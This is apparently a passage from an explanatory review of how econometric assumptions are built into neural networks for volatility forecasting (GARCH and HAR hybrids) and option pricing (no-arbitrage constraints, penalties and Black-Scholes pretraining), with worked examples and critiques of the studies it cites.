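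Changing the loss function made a much bigger difference on the stock indices. On the S&P 500, a plain LSTM trained on squared error had a test error of 0.909. Training it instead on the likelihood of a Student's t distribution, which allows for occasional extreme returns, cut the error to 0.087. The hybrid reduced this only to 0.070, and a simple recurrent network with the same t loss and no GARCH equation reached 0.068. The first LSTM's error was so high that poor training may partly explain it. Still, most of the improvement on this index came from a distributional assumption that econometricians have used for decades, built into the loss function rather than the network's architecture.

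### GARCH estimates as inputs

An older way to combine the two methods is to fit GARCH first and give the results to a network as inputs. Parrella and Wu (2026), in *Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting*, trace this to studies from 2012 and 2018. For each day, their own LSTM receives eight estimated coefficients in total, from GARCH, EGARCH (which allows for asymmetry) and a simple weighted average of past observations.

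This makes GARCH a soft assumption, much like the psychological inputs in the lottery studies. Parrella and Wu found that the hybrids usually had lower errors than both the classical models and a plain LSTM in rolling forecasts of four US stock indices from 2020 to 2025. The plain LSTM did worse than the classical models in some tests.

Training still involves an assumption about how returns are distributed. Nobody observes a day's true volatility, so Parrella and Wu train one version of the network to predict the size of the day's unexpected return multiplied by 1.25. That multiplier is correct if returns are normally distributed. If they instead followed a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which the best-performing loss function in Zhao and colleagues' tests used, even a perfectly trained network would forecast volatility about 8% too low.

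Parrella and Wu also wanted prediction intervals, which most hybrids lack. Their program forecasts the next day's volatility, draws a random return with that volatility, adds it to the history, and repeats these steps until the end of the forecast period. Running the simulation many times gives a range of possible outcomes. This requires an assumption about how returns vary around zero, which a point forecast can avoid. Such intervals tend to be too narrow. Parrella and Wu got closest to the intended coverage by drawing from the model's past errors instead of a normal distribution and by widening the intervals further.

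### A loss that pulls forecasts towards GARCH

The GARCH-Informed Neural Network, or GINN, leaves the network's inputs and structure alone and changes its loss. Xu, Liechty and colleagues (2024), in *GARCH-Informed Neural Networks for Volatility Prediction in Financial Markets*, borrowed the idea from physics, where researchers penalise networks for breaking physical laws. Their loss is

λ × (squared distance from the actual variance) + (1 − λ) × (squared distance from the GARCH forecast)

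The actual variance can't be observed, so they use the day's squared unexpected return in its place. They tried values of λ from 0 to 1 and chose 0.01, which gives 99% of the weight to matching GARCH.

Minimising the combined loss is equivalent to training the network on a single target, 1% of the actual value plus 99% of the GARCH forecast. If GARCH forecasts 2.12 and the squared return turns out to be 9, the target is 2.19. Unlike the influence of the penalty in the umbrella example, GARCH's 99% weight doesn't shrink as the data grow, because both parts of the loss are averages over days.

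Xu and colleagues trained their models on daily prices from 1992 to 2013 for seven stock indices from the United States, Britain, Japan and Hong Kong, then tested them on prices from 2013 to 2022. They report that, across three error measures, GINN improved on GARCH by an average of 5.81% and on a plain LSTM by 22.05%. On the S&P 500, GINN's mean squared error was 15.8, compared with 16.5 for GARCH and 23.2 for the LSTM. In Hong Kong and Japan, an asymmetric GARCH model had a lower squared error than GINN.

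Xu and colleagues also tried λ = 0, which trains the network only to imitate GARCH. This version beat GARCH by 5.43%, nearly as much as the full method did, so almost none of the full method's gain can come from market patterns learned from the actual variances in its loss. They say they don't know why the imitation beats GARCH, but suspect that the network smooths GARCH's forecasts.

The way they fitted GARCH may explain it. Their description suggests they re-estimated it on each 90-day window, which is very little data for this model. The coefficients would vary a lot from one window to the next. A network trained to imitate thousands of the resulting forecasts would average out much of this noise, and so would fitting GARCH once to several years of returns.

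Their test on artificial data supports this reading. They generated series from the GARCH equation itself, where GARCH with accurate coefficients should be very hard to beat, yet GARCH did better than GINN in only about half of them. Since the equation was correct, its coefficients were probably badly estimated, and the same problem would affect GARCH on the real data. Xu and colleagues instead take the close result as a sign that GINN's advantage on real indices comes from information that GARCH misses.

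The choice of λ also used some hindsight. Xu and colleagues chose it using the NASDAQ index, which they left out of the final comparison, but they judged each value by its errors from 2013 to 2022, the same years as the final tests. The NASDAQ also moves closely with the other American indices.

### GARCH inside the recurrent cell

In *Unified GARCH-Recurrent Neural Networks in Financial Volatility Forecasting* (2025), Wei, Yang and Cui put the GARCH update inside the network's cell, as Zhao and colleagues had, but let the hidden state hold many numbers instead of one. Their main model uses a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. At each step, the GRU computes its new state as usual, and the cell adds a multiple of the GARCH variance to every number in that state. Training adjusts the GARCH coefficients and the network's weights together, as in Smyl's forecasting hybrid. If the multiple is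 zero, the model is close to an ordinary GRU.

They trained on three US stock indices from 2010 to 2018 and tested on 2019, a calm year, and on 2020. For forecasts one day ahead in 2019, the GARCH-GRU's mean squared error was 69% to 77% lower than GARCH(1,1)'s. In 2020, its mean absolute error on the S&P 500 was 23% lower. But GARCH did slightly better than both of their hybrids that year when forecasting the Dow Jones seven days ahead.

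These gains are far larger than in the other studies, probably in part because of the choice of target. Wei and colleagues forecast the standard deviation of returns over a five-day window. For a one-day-ahead forecast, at least four of those returns are already known. Even if volatility never changed, leaving nothing to predict, knowing four of five independent squared returns would explain 80% of the variation in their sum. The GARCH-GRU explained 83% to 88% of the variation in its target. An ordinary GARCH forecast covers a single day, so it can't benefit from the overlap in the same way.

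At seven days there is no overlap, and the hybrid explained 39% to 49% of the variance. Its squared error was still about half of GARCH's, so the overlap doesn't fully explain its advantage. But the reported results for GARCH also contain an error. For the S&P 500 one day ahead, Wei and colleagues give GARCH an R² of −416, while their squared errors imply about 0.48.

Wei and colleagues write that their hybrids do "not consistently outperform" a plain GRU or LSTM trained in the same way, and that the differences are generally small. Nearly all of the hybrids' gain over GARCH therefore comes from the recurrent network rather than from the GARCH equation built into it.

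They argue that the equation still makes the model easier to interpret because one can read off its coefficients, but this is doubtful, since the network can rescale the GARCH variance before using it. If the cell carries its own variance forward, doubling w and a while halving that scale leaves every forecast unchanged, so the data can't determine w or a. The fitted a + b was also almost exactly 0.97 at every horizon in both hybrids, while GARCH on its own gave about 0.85. A value that steady may reflect a limit in the software rather than the market.

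Wei and colleagues also tested the older design, which feeds GARCH results into an LSTM. This allows a rough comparison of all three approaches but not a ranking, because the percentages come from different targets and periods.

| How GARCH enters | Study and test data | Error compared with GARCH(1,1) | Error compared with a network without GARCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| As inputs | Wei and colleagues: 3 US indices, 2019 | 26–37% lower | 2.7–2.8 times a transformer's |
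| As a penalty in the loss | Xu and colleagues: 7 indices, 2013–2022 | 5.81% better on average | 22.05% better than an LSTM |
| In the cell, as a multiplier | Zhao and colleagues: 5 series, about the last tenth | 0–19% lower | 5–43% lower than an LSTM |
| In the cell, added to the state | Wei and colleagues: 3 US indices, 2019 | 69–77% lower | No consistent difference from a GRU |

These are all backtests, in which researchers run a method over past data as if they were forecasting at the time. Each hybrid's inventors ran its tests and chose the markets, the dates and the amount of tuning. Three American indices that rise and fall together also provide much less evidence than three independent tests would. A gain of 5% over GARCH therefore isn't enough to show that a hybrid is better.

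A bank might care more about rare large losses than about average error. Wei and colleagues checked how often the S&P 500 fell below a limit that it should break on 1% of days. Over 230 days in 2019, the index broke the GARCH-GRU's limit and plain GARCH's limit six times each.

### A harder benchmark from intraday prices

GARCH models usually use one return a day, which is a poor measure of how much the price moved during the day. An American trading day contains 78 five-minute periods. If the price rises by 0.15% in half of them and falls by 0.15% in the other half, it ends the day where it began, and the model receives a return of zero, as if the price hadn't moved. Squaring the 78 returns, measured in percent, and adding them up gives 1.76, or a volatility of 1.3%. Economists call this sum realised variance. It makes volatility almost observable, so they can forecast it with an ordinary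 regression.

The standard regression is the heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, which Fulvio Corsi published in 2009:

volatility tomorrow = c₀ + c₁·(today) + c₂·(average of the last 5 days) + c₃·(average of the last 22 days)

Suppose a HAR model has a constant of 0.1 and coefficients of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 on today's volatility, its weekly average and its monthly average. If those volatilities are 2%, 1.5% and 1.2%, the forecast is 1.59%. Today's volatility gets a total weight of 0.47, each of the four days before it 0.07, and each of the 17 days before those 0.01. The model assumes that three levels of weight describe well enough how past volatility affects future volatility. Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev (2022), in *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting*, say that HAR has largely replaced GARCH(1,1) as the benchmark.

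Xu, Zhao, Wei and their colleagues didn't compare their hybrids with HAR, and the larger studies below didn't include a GARCH hybrid, so we can't tell from this evidence whether the hybrids would also beat HAR, the stronger benchmark. The larger studies show how hard it is for networks in general to beat HAR.

### Who gets fresh data

Christensen and colleagues found that neural networks forecast the realised variance of Dow Jones stocks better than HAR, especially at longer horizons, even when both used only HAR's three inputs. This suggests that HAR's linear form makes it somewhat less accurate. In *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample*, Pollok (2022) tested other machine-learning methods on all S&P 500 companies from 1993 to 2019 and found it hard to beat the benchmarks clearly on the usual error measures.

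In *HARd to Beat*, Audrino and Chassot (2024) argue that when machine learning beat HAR in earlier studies, it was often because HAR had been fitted badly. One study they discuss re-estimated HAR only every 250 days. Audrino and Chassot found that refitting it every two days instead of daily already made its forecasts noticeably worse. In their own test on 1,445 American stocks, they refitted HAR every day to the latest 630 days of data.

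They scored the forecasts with QLIKE, a common loss for volatility:

QLIKE = actual / forecast − ln(actual / forecast) − 1

where both numbers are variances. Forecasting 1 when the variance is 2 costs 0.31, while forecasting 2 when it is 1 costs 0.19, so the measure is harder on forecasts that are too low. From January 2022 to November 2023, the best version of HAR without extra inputs averaged 0.314. Random forests and boosted trees averaged 0.350, and a feed-forward network 0.477.

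This comparison is lopsided too. Audrino and Chassot trained the network and the trees once, on data up to the end of 2020, and used 2021 data to choose their settings. By late 2023, these models were still using relationships learned from data that ended nearly three years earlier, while HAR's estimates included the previous day's prices. They did not retrain the models daily because it would have taken about 460 times as long, which for the network means roughly three hours per stock instead of 25 seconds.

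The result is therefore weak evidence that HAR's equation is better than a network's, and stronger evidence about how people can use the two models. Any model that someone fits once and never refits depends on the market staying the same for years, whatever the model's functional form. HAR is so easy to refit that its users can assume much less stability, which may help more than a flexible curve.

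### Pretrained networks against HAR

Pretrained networks, like those in the forecasting benchmarks, do not need retraining. In *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, Brini (2026), who had no method of his own to promote, compared nine of them, including versions of Chronos and TimesFM, with eight econometric models. The data covered 50 stocks, currencies and futures. He refitted the econometric models every day on 1,000 days of data, and most of the networks received the same 1,000 days as input.

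Six of the nine networks failed to beat a logarithmic version of HAR at any horizon. Only Tiny Time Mixers, the smallest network, beat it at one day, one week and one month. Its average QLIKE one day ahead was 1.6% lower than logarithmic HAR's, while the worst network's was 54% higher. The small margin at one day and one week disappeared when Brini corrected every model for forecasting too high or too low on average. The margin was worth a few hundredths of a percent a year, before trading costs, to an investor aiming for constant volatility.

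The ranking depended on the error measure. Several of the networks beat logarithmic HAR on squared error, but their variance forecasts were lower than HAR's, which QLIKE penalizes. A study that reported only squared error could have concluded from the same forecasts that the neural networks were better.

A plain average of the forecasts from Tiny Time Mixers and logarithmic HAR was as accurate as the best single model. For at least 98% of the assets, a statistical test could not distinguish it from the best. Combining the two methods helps because they make different mistakes, even though neither is clearly better. This is about the simplest hybrid possible, since it needs no GARCH equation or new training.

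### Learning only how to add up the day

Chan and Chan (2026), in *Neural Realized Measures*, used a network for the narrower task of weighting the five-minute periods in realised variance. The standard measure counts every period equally, although some may be more useful for predicting the next day's volatility. The network gives each period a positive weight, based on the time of day and on how the price has been moving. The weights must average 1, and a penalty discourages unequal weights. HAR or another simple regression then makes the forecast from the weighted total. Equal weights reproduce the classical method, so the network can only relax the assumption that every period counts equally.

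They tested it on six cryptocurrencies from June 2024 to May 2026, with three regressions and three ways of measuring a period's contribution. The learned weights lowered QLIKE in all 54 comparisons. With HAR, QLIKE fell by an average of 8.15%, but root mean squared error fell by only 1.3%. Two more flexible networks, HARNet and DeepVol, had average QLIKE losses of 0.442 and 0.439, compared with 0.397 for the classical models and 0.374 for the learned weights.

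The network replaces one assumption that economists had little reason to defend and keeps the rest of the model. This may be why it improved on HAR when less constrained networks did worse. But Chan and Chan ran the test themselves, and the 54 comparisons reuse the same six coins over the same two years. Cryptocurrencies also trade around the clock, while stocks have an opening, a close and a night without trading, so the network would have to learn a different pattern of weights for stocks.

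## Option and stock prices: adding the no-arbitrage condition to networks

An option's price depends heavily on how volatile the underlying asset will be. A call option gives its holder the right to buy an asset on a set date at a fixed price, called the strike. If a share trades at 120 euros on that date, a call with a strike of 110 euros pays 10 euros. If the share trades at 105 euros, the holder lets the call lapse and loses only the price paid for it. A put option gives the right to sell, so it pays when the share ends below the strike.

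The best-known pricing formula, Black-Scholes, dates from 1973. It values a call at

S·Φ(d₁) − K·exp(−r·t)·Φ(d₂)

with d₁ = (ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)·t) / (σ·√t) and d₂ = d₁ − σ·√t

Here S is the asset's price, K the strike, r the interest rate, t the maturity in years and σ the volatility. Φ(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d. If S and K are both 100, the interest rate is zero and volatility is 20% a year, a three-month call is worth 3.99 and a twelve-month call 7.97.

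The Black-Scholes formula assumes constant volatility. In *Deep Smoothing of the Implied Volatility Surface*, Ackerer, Tagasovska and Vatter (2019) list other assumptions they consider unrealistic: prices never jump, trading is continuous and costs nothing, and log returns are normally distributed. Traders often solve the formula for the σ that matches an option's market price, which they call implied volatility. If Black-Scholes were right, all options on an index would have the same implied volatility, but in market prices it varies with the strike. In *Teaching Economics to the Machines*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that S&P 500 puts with 10 to 60 days left had an average implied volatility of 50% for strikes up to 22% below the index and 12% for strikes up to 28% above it.

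A network can learn prices from strikes, maturities and market data without any of these assumptions. Yang, Zheng and Hospedales (2016), in *Gated Neural Networks for Option Pricing*, note that some researchers count this as an advantage over econometric methods. But an ordinary network also drops a much weaker assumption, the no-arbitrage condition that no combination of trades offers a chance of profit at no cost and with no risk of loss.

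### Shape rules for call prices

For calls on an asset that pays no dividends, no-arbitrage implies that:

- a call with a higher strike never costs more
- the price is convex in the strike, so a call costs no more than the average of two calls whose strikes are equally far above and below its own
- a call with a longer maturity never costs less
- the price is never above the asset's own price, or below what the holder would gain by buying at the strike today.

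Suppose a network predicts prices of 8, 5.5 and 2 for calls with strikes of 95, 100 and 105. The prices fall as the strike rises, as they should, but 5.5 is more than 5, the average of 8 and 2. A trader who could deal at these prices would buy the two outer calls for 10 and sell two of the middle ones for 11. She would receive 1 now, and the table shows what happens later.

| Share price at maturity | Received from the two outer calls | Paid on the two middle calls | Net |
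|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 97 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 103 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 110 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

She can't lose, and she gains more if the share ends near 100. The cost of this combination, known as a butterfly, therefore reflects the market's estimate of the probability that the share will end near 100, adjusted for risk. More exactly, the second derivative of the call price with respect to the strike is a discounted probability density, so a network that breaks the convexity rule implies a negative probability.

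Small errors can cause this. If the correct middle price were 4.9, the network would have been only 0.6 too high on one option. Trading costs can also make a violation unprofitable to exploit. If dealers bought each call for 0.30 less than its quoted midpoint and sold it for 0.30 more, the trader would pay 1.20 in costs on four calls to collect 1.

### Violations by an ordinary network

Brini, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Models of the Time Evolution of SPX Option Prices*, measured how often an unconstrained network breaks no-arbitrage rules. They trained small networks, with two hidden layers of four units each, on S&P 500 puts from 1996 to 2022. They then varied the strike or maturity of each of 123,587 options step by step and checked how the predicted price changed. Predicted prices rose with the strike, as put prices should, in 93.5% of cases, were convex in the strike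 in 95.1%, and rose with maturity in 82.9%.

Brini and colleagues conclude that their network produces arbitrage-free prices even though they did not impose the no-arbitrage conditions. That conclusion is too strong, because the network failed the maturity test on about one option in six. However, most of the violations were tiny and appeared only after large changes to the original strike or maturity.

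Some of the maturity failures may not be arbitrage, because a put can be worth less when it has longer to run. Suppose a put has a strike of 100 and the share is worth 50 and will almost certainly stay well below 100. With interest at 5%, the put is worth about 45 if the holder receives the 100 in one year and about 40 if she has to wait two. The researchers also trained separate networks for options with strikes above and below the index, and switched between them when a changed strike crossed the index level. This switch could easily produce a kink where the two networks meet.

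### Networks that cannot break the rules

One remedy is to design the network so that no setting of its weights can break certain rules, much as Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown did with the order of actions in games. Dugas, Bengio and colleagues built such an option network in 2000. The basic version in Yang and colleagues calculates

price / S = sum over hidden units of e^u × softplus(b − e^w·m) × sigmoid(c + e^v·t)

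before discounting, where m is the strike divided by S. Training chooses u, b, w, c and v for each unit. Softplus(x) is ln(1 + e^x), a rising curve that bends upwards, and the sigmoid rises from 0 to 1.

If b and e^w are both 10 in one unit, its softplus returns 0.974, 0.693 and 0.474 at strikes of 95%, 100% and 105% of the share price. The values fall, and the middle one is below the average of the outer two, 0.724. Both properties hold for any weights because e^w is always positive, and adding up units with positive multipliers preserves them. A longer maturity can only increase the sigmoid. The design doesn't guarantee the limits on the price, so Yang and colleagues added artificial options with known values to the training data, such as calls that expire immediately.

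They tested the network on about 3 million S&P 500 option quotes from 1996 to 2016, training it on five days of quotes and predicting the next day's. Its average percentage error was 35%, the worst of the methods they compared. The network from Dugas and colleagues had an error of 26%, Black-Scholes 22%, and an econometric model with price jumps 10%.

With only five hidden units, the network may have been too small, but its architecture also has a restriction that adding units wouldn't remove. Each unit multiplies a quantity that falls with the strike by one that rises with maturity, so extending the maturity must add at least as much to the price of a low-strike call as to that of a high-strike call. In the earlier Black-Scholes example, going from three to twelve months adds 3.98 to the price of a call with a strike of 100 but only about 0.03 to that of a call with a strike of 60. The design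 that enforces some weak assumptions therefore also imposes a strong, false one, and the network can't reproduce Black-Scholes prices even though they allow no arbitrage.

Yang and colleagues got much better results by mixing nine of these networks, with weights that depend on strike and maturity. The error fell to 6.8%, lower than for any other method in their test. But the mixture no longer guarantees convexity, so they added a penalty for violations. They say it still guarantees that call prices fall as the strike rises, but it doesn't. Suppose one network prices calls at 6 and 5.9 for two neighbouring strikes, and another prices them at 9 and 8.9. If the mixture puts 90% of the weight on the first network at the lower strike and 90% on the second at the higher strike, the price rises from 6.3 to 8.6.

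They also found that their networks did worse when trained on more days of data. Their explanation is that combining several days assumes the market stays the same over them.

*Deep Local Volatility* (Chataigner, Crépey and Dixon, 2020) compared networks with hard constraints, soft constraints and no constraints, using put options on Germany's DAX index from August 2001. Each network was trained on about 200 market prices. The hard-constrained network has non-negative weights throughout, and its first layer processes strike and maturity separately. The index stood at about 5,600, and the errors below are root mean squared errors in index points.

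| Network | Error on test prices | Violations at test points |
|---|---|---|
| Separate inputs, non-negative weights | 28.91 | 0 of 360 |
| Separate inputs, penalties | 4.09 | 2 of 360 |
| Fully connected, penalties | 3.53 | 0 of 360 |
| Fully connected, no constraints | 3.77 | 44 of 360 |

Chataigner and colleagues attribute the large error of the hard version to its missing connections. But the network in the second row has the same missing connections and does nearly as well as the fully connected ones, so the non-negative weights are a likelier cause. They force a longer maturity to add more to a put's price the higher its strike, which is the mirror image of the gated network's restriction. Real puts with very high strikes gain little from a longer maturity.

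The test prices came from an econometric model fitted to the same market data, so the errors measure agreement with that model, not with actual trades. But a gap of 25 points is too large for the choice of test prices to explain.

### Penalties for violations

A softer remedy leaves the network free and adds a penalty to its loss:

total loss = prediction error + λ × average of max(0, size of violation)

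For the three calls in the butterfly, the violation is 2 × 5.5 − 8 − 2 = 1. If the middle price were 4.8, the sum would be −0.4 and the penalty would be zero. Unlike the penalties that pull forecasts towards GARCH, this one does not affect predictions that obey the rule. It also requires no market price, so the researcher can apply it at strikes and maturities that nobody has traded.

Ackerer and colleagues applied such penalties to implied volatility. Their network produces a correction factor that multiplies a standard formula for how implied volatility varies with strike and maturity. Under the maturity rule, squared implied volatility multiplied by maturity in years must not fall as maturity increases. Implied volatilities of 30% at three months and 14% at twelve months would break this rule, because the product falls from 0.0225 to 0.0196.

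They refitted the network each day to S&P 500 options in two periods, early 2018 and the financial crisis of late 2008. In the harder test, they trained it only on strikes from the middle of the range and tested it on the rest, including the extremes. The table shows the median daily error in percentage points of implied volatility.

| Weight on the penalties (λ) | January–April 2018 | September–December 2008 |
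|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

The strong penalty also nearly always removed the violations. When the training options instead covered the whole range of strikes, the penalties did not change the median test error in 2018. In 2008, the strong penalty reduced the error only from 3.5 to 3.3, while the weaker one raised it to 7.1, so a moderate penalty can do worse than either a strong one or none.

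Penalties usually make a network fit its training data worse. A worse fit can be desirable, because quoted prices may be out of date, and the midpoints between dealers' buying and selling prices can violate the no-arbitrage condition. The S&P 500 quotes on 13 April 2018 appeared to violate it, and the penalised network smoothed out the violations. Anyone who uses that network has to assume that the violations were errors in the quotes rather than failures of the theory.

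A network's option prices can obey the no-arbitrage rules and still imply unrealistic volatility. Chataigner and colleagues used a network's predictions to calculate local volatility, which is the volatility at each date and index level that would produce those prices. The calculation divides by the convexity in the strike, and the rules allow a convexity very close to zero, so local volatility can become enormous. When they used local volatility to reprice the original market options, the fully connected network with penalties had an error of 50.8 points on 8 August. Adding a penalty for local volatility outside the range from 5% to 40% reduced the error to 7.4, though an older method without a network still did better, at 5.6. Excluding the absurd values required an ordinary assumption about how volatile stock markets can be, in addition to the no-arbitrage rules.

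### Pretraining on Black-Scholes prices

Chen and colleagues started with Black-Scholes, a complete pricing theory that they knew to be wrong. They calculated 800,000 Black-Scholes prices for randomly chosen inputs and trained a network with about 7,800 parameters to reproduce them. They also trained it to match how the theoretical prices respond to changes in the index and in volatility. They then continued training on three months of real S&P 500 put prices, using small steps and stopping early, and predicted prices over the next three months. They repeated this second stage every quarter from 2001 to early 2023.

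The starting point and small steps keep the network's weights near values that reproduce Black-Scholes, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero. This soft assumption enters through simulated data, like the synthetic series used to train Chronos-2, but the user then trains the network on real prices as well.

The table gives the median error in each quarter, averaged over all quarters, in percentage points of implied volatility. The "plain" networks have the same design and start from random weights unless otherwise noted.

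| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Heston model | 34.0 |
| Plain network | 12.2 |
| Plain network with a penalty for deviating from Black-Scholes | 9.8 |
| Plain network with only the six Black-Scholes inputs | 7.0 |
| Network pretrained on no-arbitrage limits | 6.6 |
| Plain network starting from the previous quarter's weights | 4.1 |
| Network pretrained on Black-Scholes | 3.9 |

The pretrained network's error was about a third of the plain network's and about a ninth of the Heston model's. Heston, an econometric model from 1993, extends Black-Scholes by letting volatility vary. The comparison with Heston is weak evidence about theory's merits because Chen and colleagues held its parameters fixed across three months of data and the three months after, although such models are usually fitted to a single day. An error of 34 points would make any model useless to a trader. Chen, Didisheim and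 Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep surrogates for finance*, trained a network to imitate a structural option model so that they could refit the model at high frequency and measure how unstable its parameters are.

The plain network had 16 inputs, including recent returns and trading volume. Dropping the ten that Black-Scholes doesn't use closed more than 60% of the gap in error between it and the pretrained network. Pretraining has a similar effect, because in the simulated data those ten inputs are random numbers that don't affect the price. Much of the theory's contribution was therefore to identify which inputs to ignore. It also provided information about the shape of the price function, since a pretrained network with the same six inputs still had an error of only 4.0.

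Pretraining on no-arbitrage limits teaches the network a particular price within those limits, so it isn't quite a test of a weaker assumption. For each simulated put, Chen and colleagues drew a price at random between the lowest and highest values that no-arbitrage permits. A network trained to minimise absolute error on such data learns the middle of the range. With the index at 4,000 and no interest or dividends, a put with a strike of 4,000 could be worth anything from 0 to 4,000, so the network would start from about 2,000. At a volatility of 20%, Black-Scholes would value a three-month put at about 160. Pretraining on the random prices still nearly halved the plain network's error, which suggests that some of the benefit of pretraining has little to do with the theory's exact prices.

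### Data, stress and wrong theories

When Chen and colleagues cut the real training data to a tenth, the plain network's error rose by 11 points and the pretrained network's by 2. More price history could make up for most of the missing theory. A plain network that started each quarter from its previous weights nearly matched the pretrained one over the whole sample, but it did visibly worse for the first eight to ten years. Pretraining on Black-Scholes thus substituted for roughly a decade of option prices, which a trader in a newly created option wouldn't have.

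Pretraining also made the results depend less on the random seed. For the last quarter of 2008, the researchers retrained both networks with different seeds. The middle half of the plain network's errors spanned 13.5 points, compared with 0.7 for the pretrained network's.

The pretrained network's advantage was larger when the market had recently been volatile, when volatility had risen since the training period, and for options unlike those in the training data. It was smaller for options with two weeks or less to run, which are sensitive to sudden jumps in the index that Black-Scholes leaves out. But it was largest for options with strikes far from the index, where Black-Scholes is also badly wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that prices there are so sparse and noisy that even poor guidance helps. Together, these factors explained less than 2% of the variation in the advantage between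 individual options, so a trader couldn't use them to decide which network to trust for a given option.

To control how wrong the theory was, they simulated data from

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁·x₂ + noise

and pretrained a network on a theory that included only part of the x₁·x₂ term, or none of it. With 100 very noisy observations, pretraining helped even when the theory omitted the term completely. With 1,000 observations, or with less noise, pretraining on the worst theories did more harm than good, which researchers call negative transfer. When the test cases lay outside the range of the training data, pretraining helped in almost every setting.

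### Estimating the theory and the network together

Chen and colleagues gave Black-Scholes a volatility taken from the market. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Structured Knowledge and Data*, instead estimate the theory's parameters and the network's weights at the same time. They minimise

average of (network − market price)² + λ × average of (network − theory)²

The second average covers randomly chosen inputs as well as observed ones, so it guides the network where there are no trades. Gradient descent adjusts both the network and the theory's parameters to bring the two closer together. If the theory is Black-Scholes, its only free parameter is volatility, which the user can read off after training.

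The most flexible theory Cao and colleagues tried assumes little more than no-arbitrage. Under that condition, an option's price equals its discounted average payoff under some set of risk-adjusted probabilities. They made those probabilities the parameters, one for each of 200 possible index levels at each of ten maturities, or 2,000 in all. At each maturity, the theoretical call prices are convex and falling in the strike, because every possible payoff has those properties and no probability can be negative. The final predictions come from the network, though, and the loss only pulls them towards these theoretical prices.

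They trained on three months of S&P 500 call options, tested on each of the next two months, and repeated this 317 times between 1996 and 2022. The joint method's pricing errors were roughly 10% to 15% lower than those of the leading networks, with larger gains in volatile markets. Four of the eight versions they compared were significantly better than a plain network in the first test month, and all eight were in the second.

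The plain network beat Black-Scholes in the first month but lost to it in the second, and also lost to the Heston model. Chen and colleagues found that Heston did far worse than the plain network, but they used puts rather than calls, included very short maturities, and measured errors in implied volatility instead of price. Whether a network prices options better than theoretical models evidently depends a lot on such choices.

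A network with penalties for breaking the shape rules did worse than the plain network in the first month and no better in the second. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training a network on its own derivatives. The contrast with Ackerer and colleagues, who predicted missing prices on the same day, may have a simpler explanation. The shape rules relate prices on a given day to one another, but they don't determine how the whole set of prices will change by the next month.

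Cao and colleagues also tested how well each model's prices could guide a hedge, in which a trader who has sold a call holds enough of the index to offset changes in the call's value. All versions of the joint method hedged better than the plain network, and simple theories generally worked better than complicated ones. Cao and colleagues describe a network pretrained on the Heston model as a competing method but leave it out of their main pricing comparisons, so it is unclear whether joint estimation improves on pretraining.

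### How much of a false theory remains

More data can correct for a false theory under some of these methods but not others. Suppose options of a certain type trade at 10 on average. Black-Scholes gives them a value of 8 with a volatility fixed in advance, and 9.5 with the single volatility that best fits all options. The table shows what a fully flexible network would predict with unlimited data and λ = 1.

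| How the theory enters | Prediction |
|---|---|
| As the only permitted rule, with volatility fixed | 8 |
| As a penalty, with volatility fixed | 9 |
| As a penalty, with volatility estimated jointly | 9.75 |
| Through pretraining | Starts at 8 and can move towards 10 until training stops |

Cao and colleagues show that with a squared penalty, the prediction is (market average + λ × theory) / (1 + λ). As with the GARCH penalty, more data don't reduce the theory's weight. Joint estimation reduces the bias by improving the theory, but the rest persists unless the user lowers λ.

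Pretraining has no λ, and Chen and colleagues present this as an advantage. When they mixed simulated and real prices in a single training set, the best mixture for each quarter gave an error of 4.2 points, close to the pretrained network's 3.9. But finding that mixture required knowing the test results, and using the previous quarter's best mixture instead gave an error of 10.9 points. The user of a pretrained network still controls the theory's influence through the size of the training steps and the rule for stopping. Chen and colleagues chose the step size once, using data from 2000.

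*Finance-Informed Neural Network* (2024) relies on theory even more. Its method learns from movements in the underlying asset and the requirement that a hedging portfolio replicate the option, without fitting any option prices. It can therefore price options that have no market yet, but option prices can't correct it if replication fails in practice.

### From options to stocks

The shape rules work because a call's payoff is a known function of the share price. No such function links one company's shares to another's, so for stocks the no-arbitrage condition takes a more abstract form. It says that there is a positive quantity M, the stochastic discount factor, for which

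average of (M × excess return) = 0

for every stock and every portfolio, where the excess return is the return above the safe interest rate. M is high in bad times, when investors value an extra euro most.

Suppose booms and recessions are equally likely, and M is 0.8 in a boom and 1.2 in a recession. A stock with an excess return of 12% in a boom and −8% in a recession satisfies the condition, because 0.8 × 12 equals 1.2 × 8. Its average excess return is 2%. A stock with an excess return of −3% in a boom and 2% in a recession also satisfies the condition, although its average is −0.5%. Investors accept the negative average because the stock does better in recessions, when they most need the money.

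A network trained only to forecast returns must learn each stock's average return from noisy past returns. A network trained on the no-arbitrage condition instead estimates M, for example from company characteristics and economic data, and its loss is the squared average of M times the excess return across many portfolios. Chen and colleagues cite several papers, including a 2024 paper by Chen, Pelger and Zhu, that use no-arbitrage to estimate models of stock returns, including M itself. Unlike pure forecasting, training on the condition assumes that the same M must explain the average returns of all stocks.

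The no-arbitrage condition by itself excludes very little. With 50 years of monthly returns on 25 portfolios, there are 600 values of M to choose and only 25 equations to satisfy, so a sufficiently flexible network could usually fit the past exactly in many ways. As with other overparameterised networks, its other assumptions then determine its predictions for new data.

The condition also ignores trading costs. Suppose a portfolio of small companies earns an excess return of 1% a month, but an investor must replace all its holdings every month, paying 0.3% to sell and 0.3% to buy. She keeps 0.4%. A network trained on returns before costs would have to model the full 1% as a reward for risk, including the 0.6% that no investor could collect.
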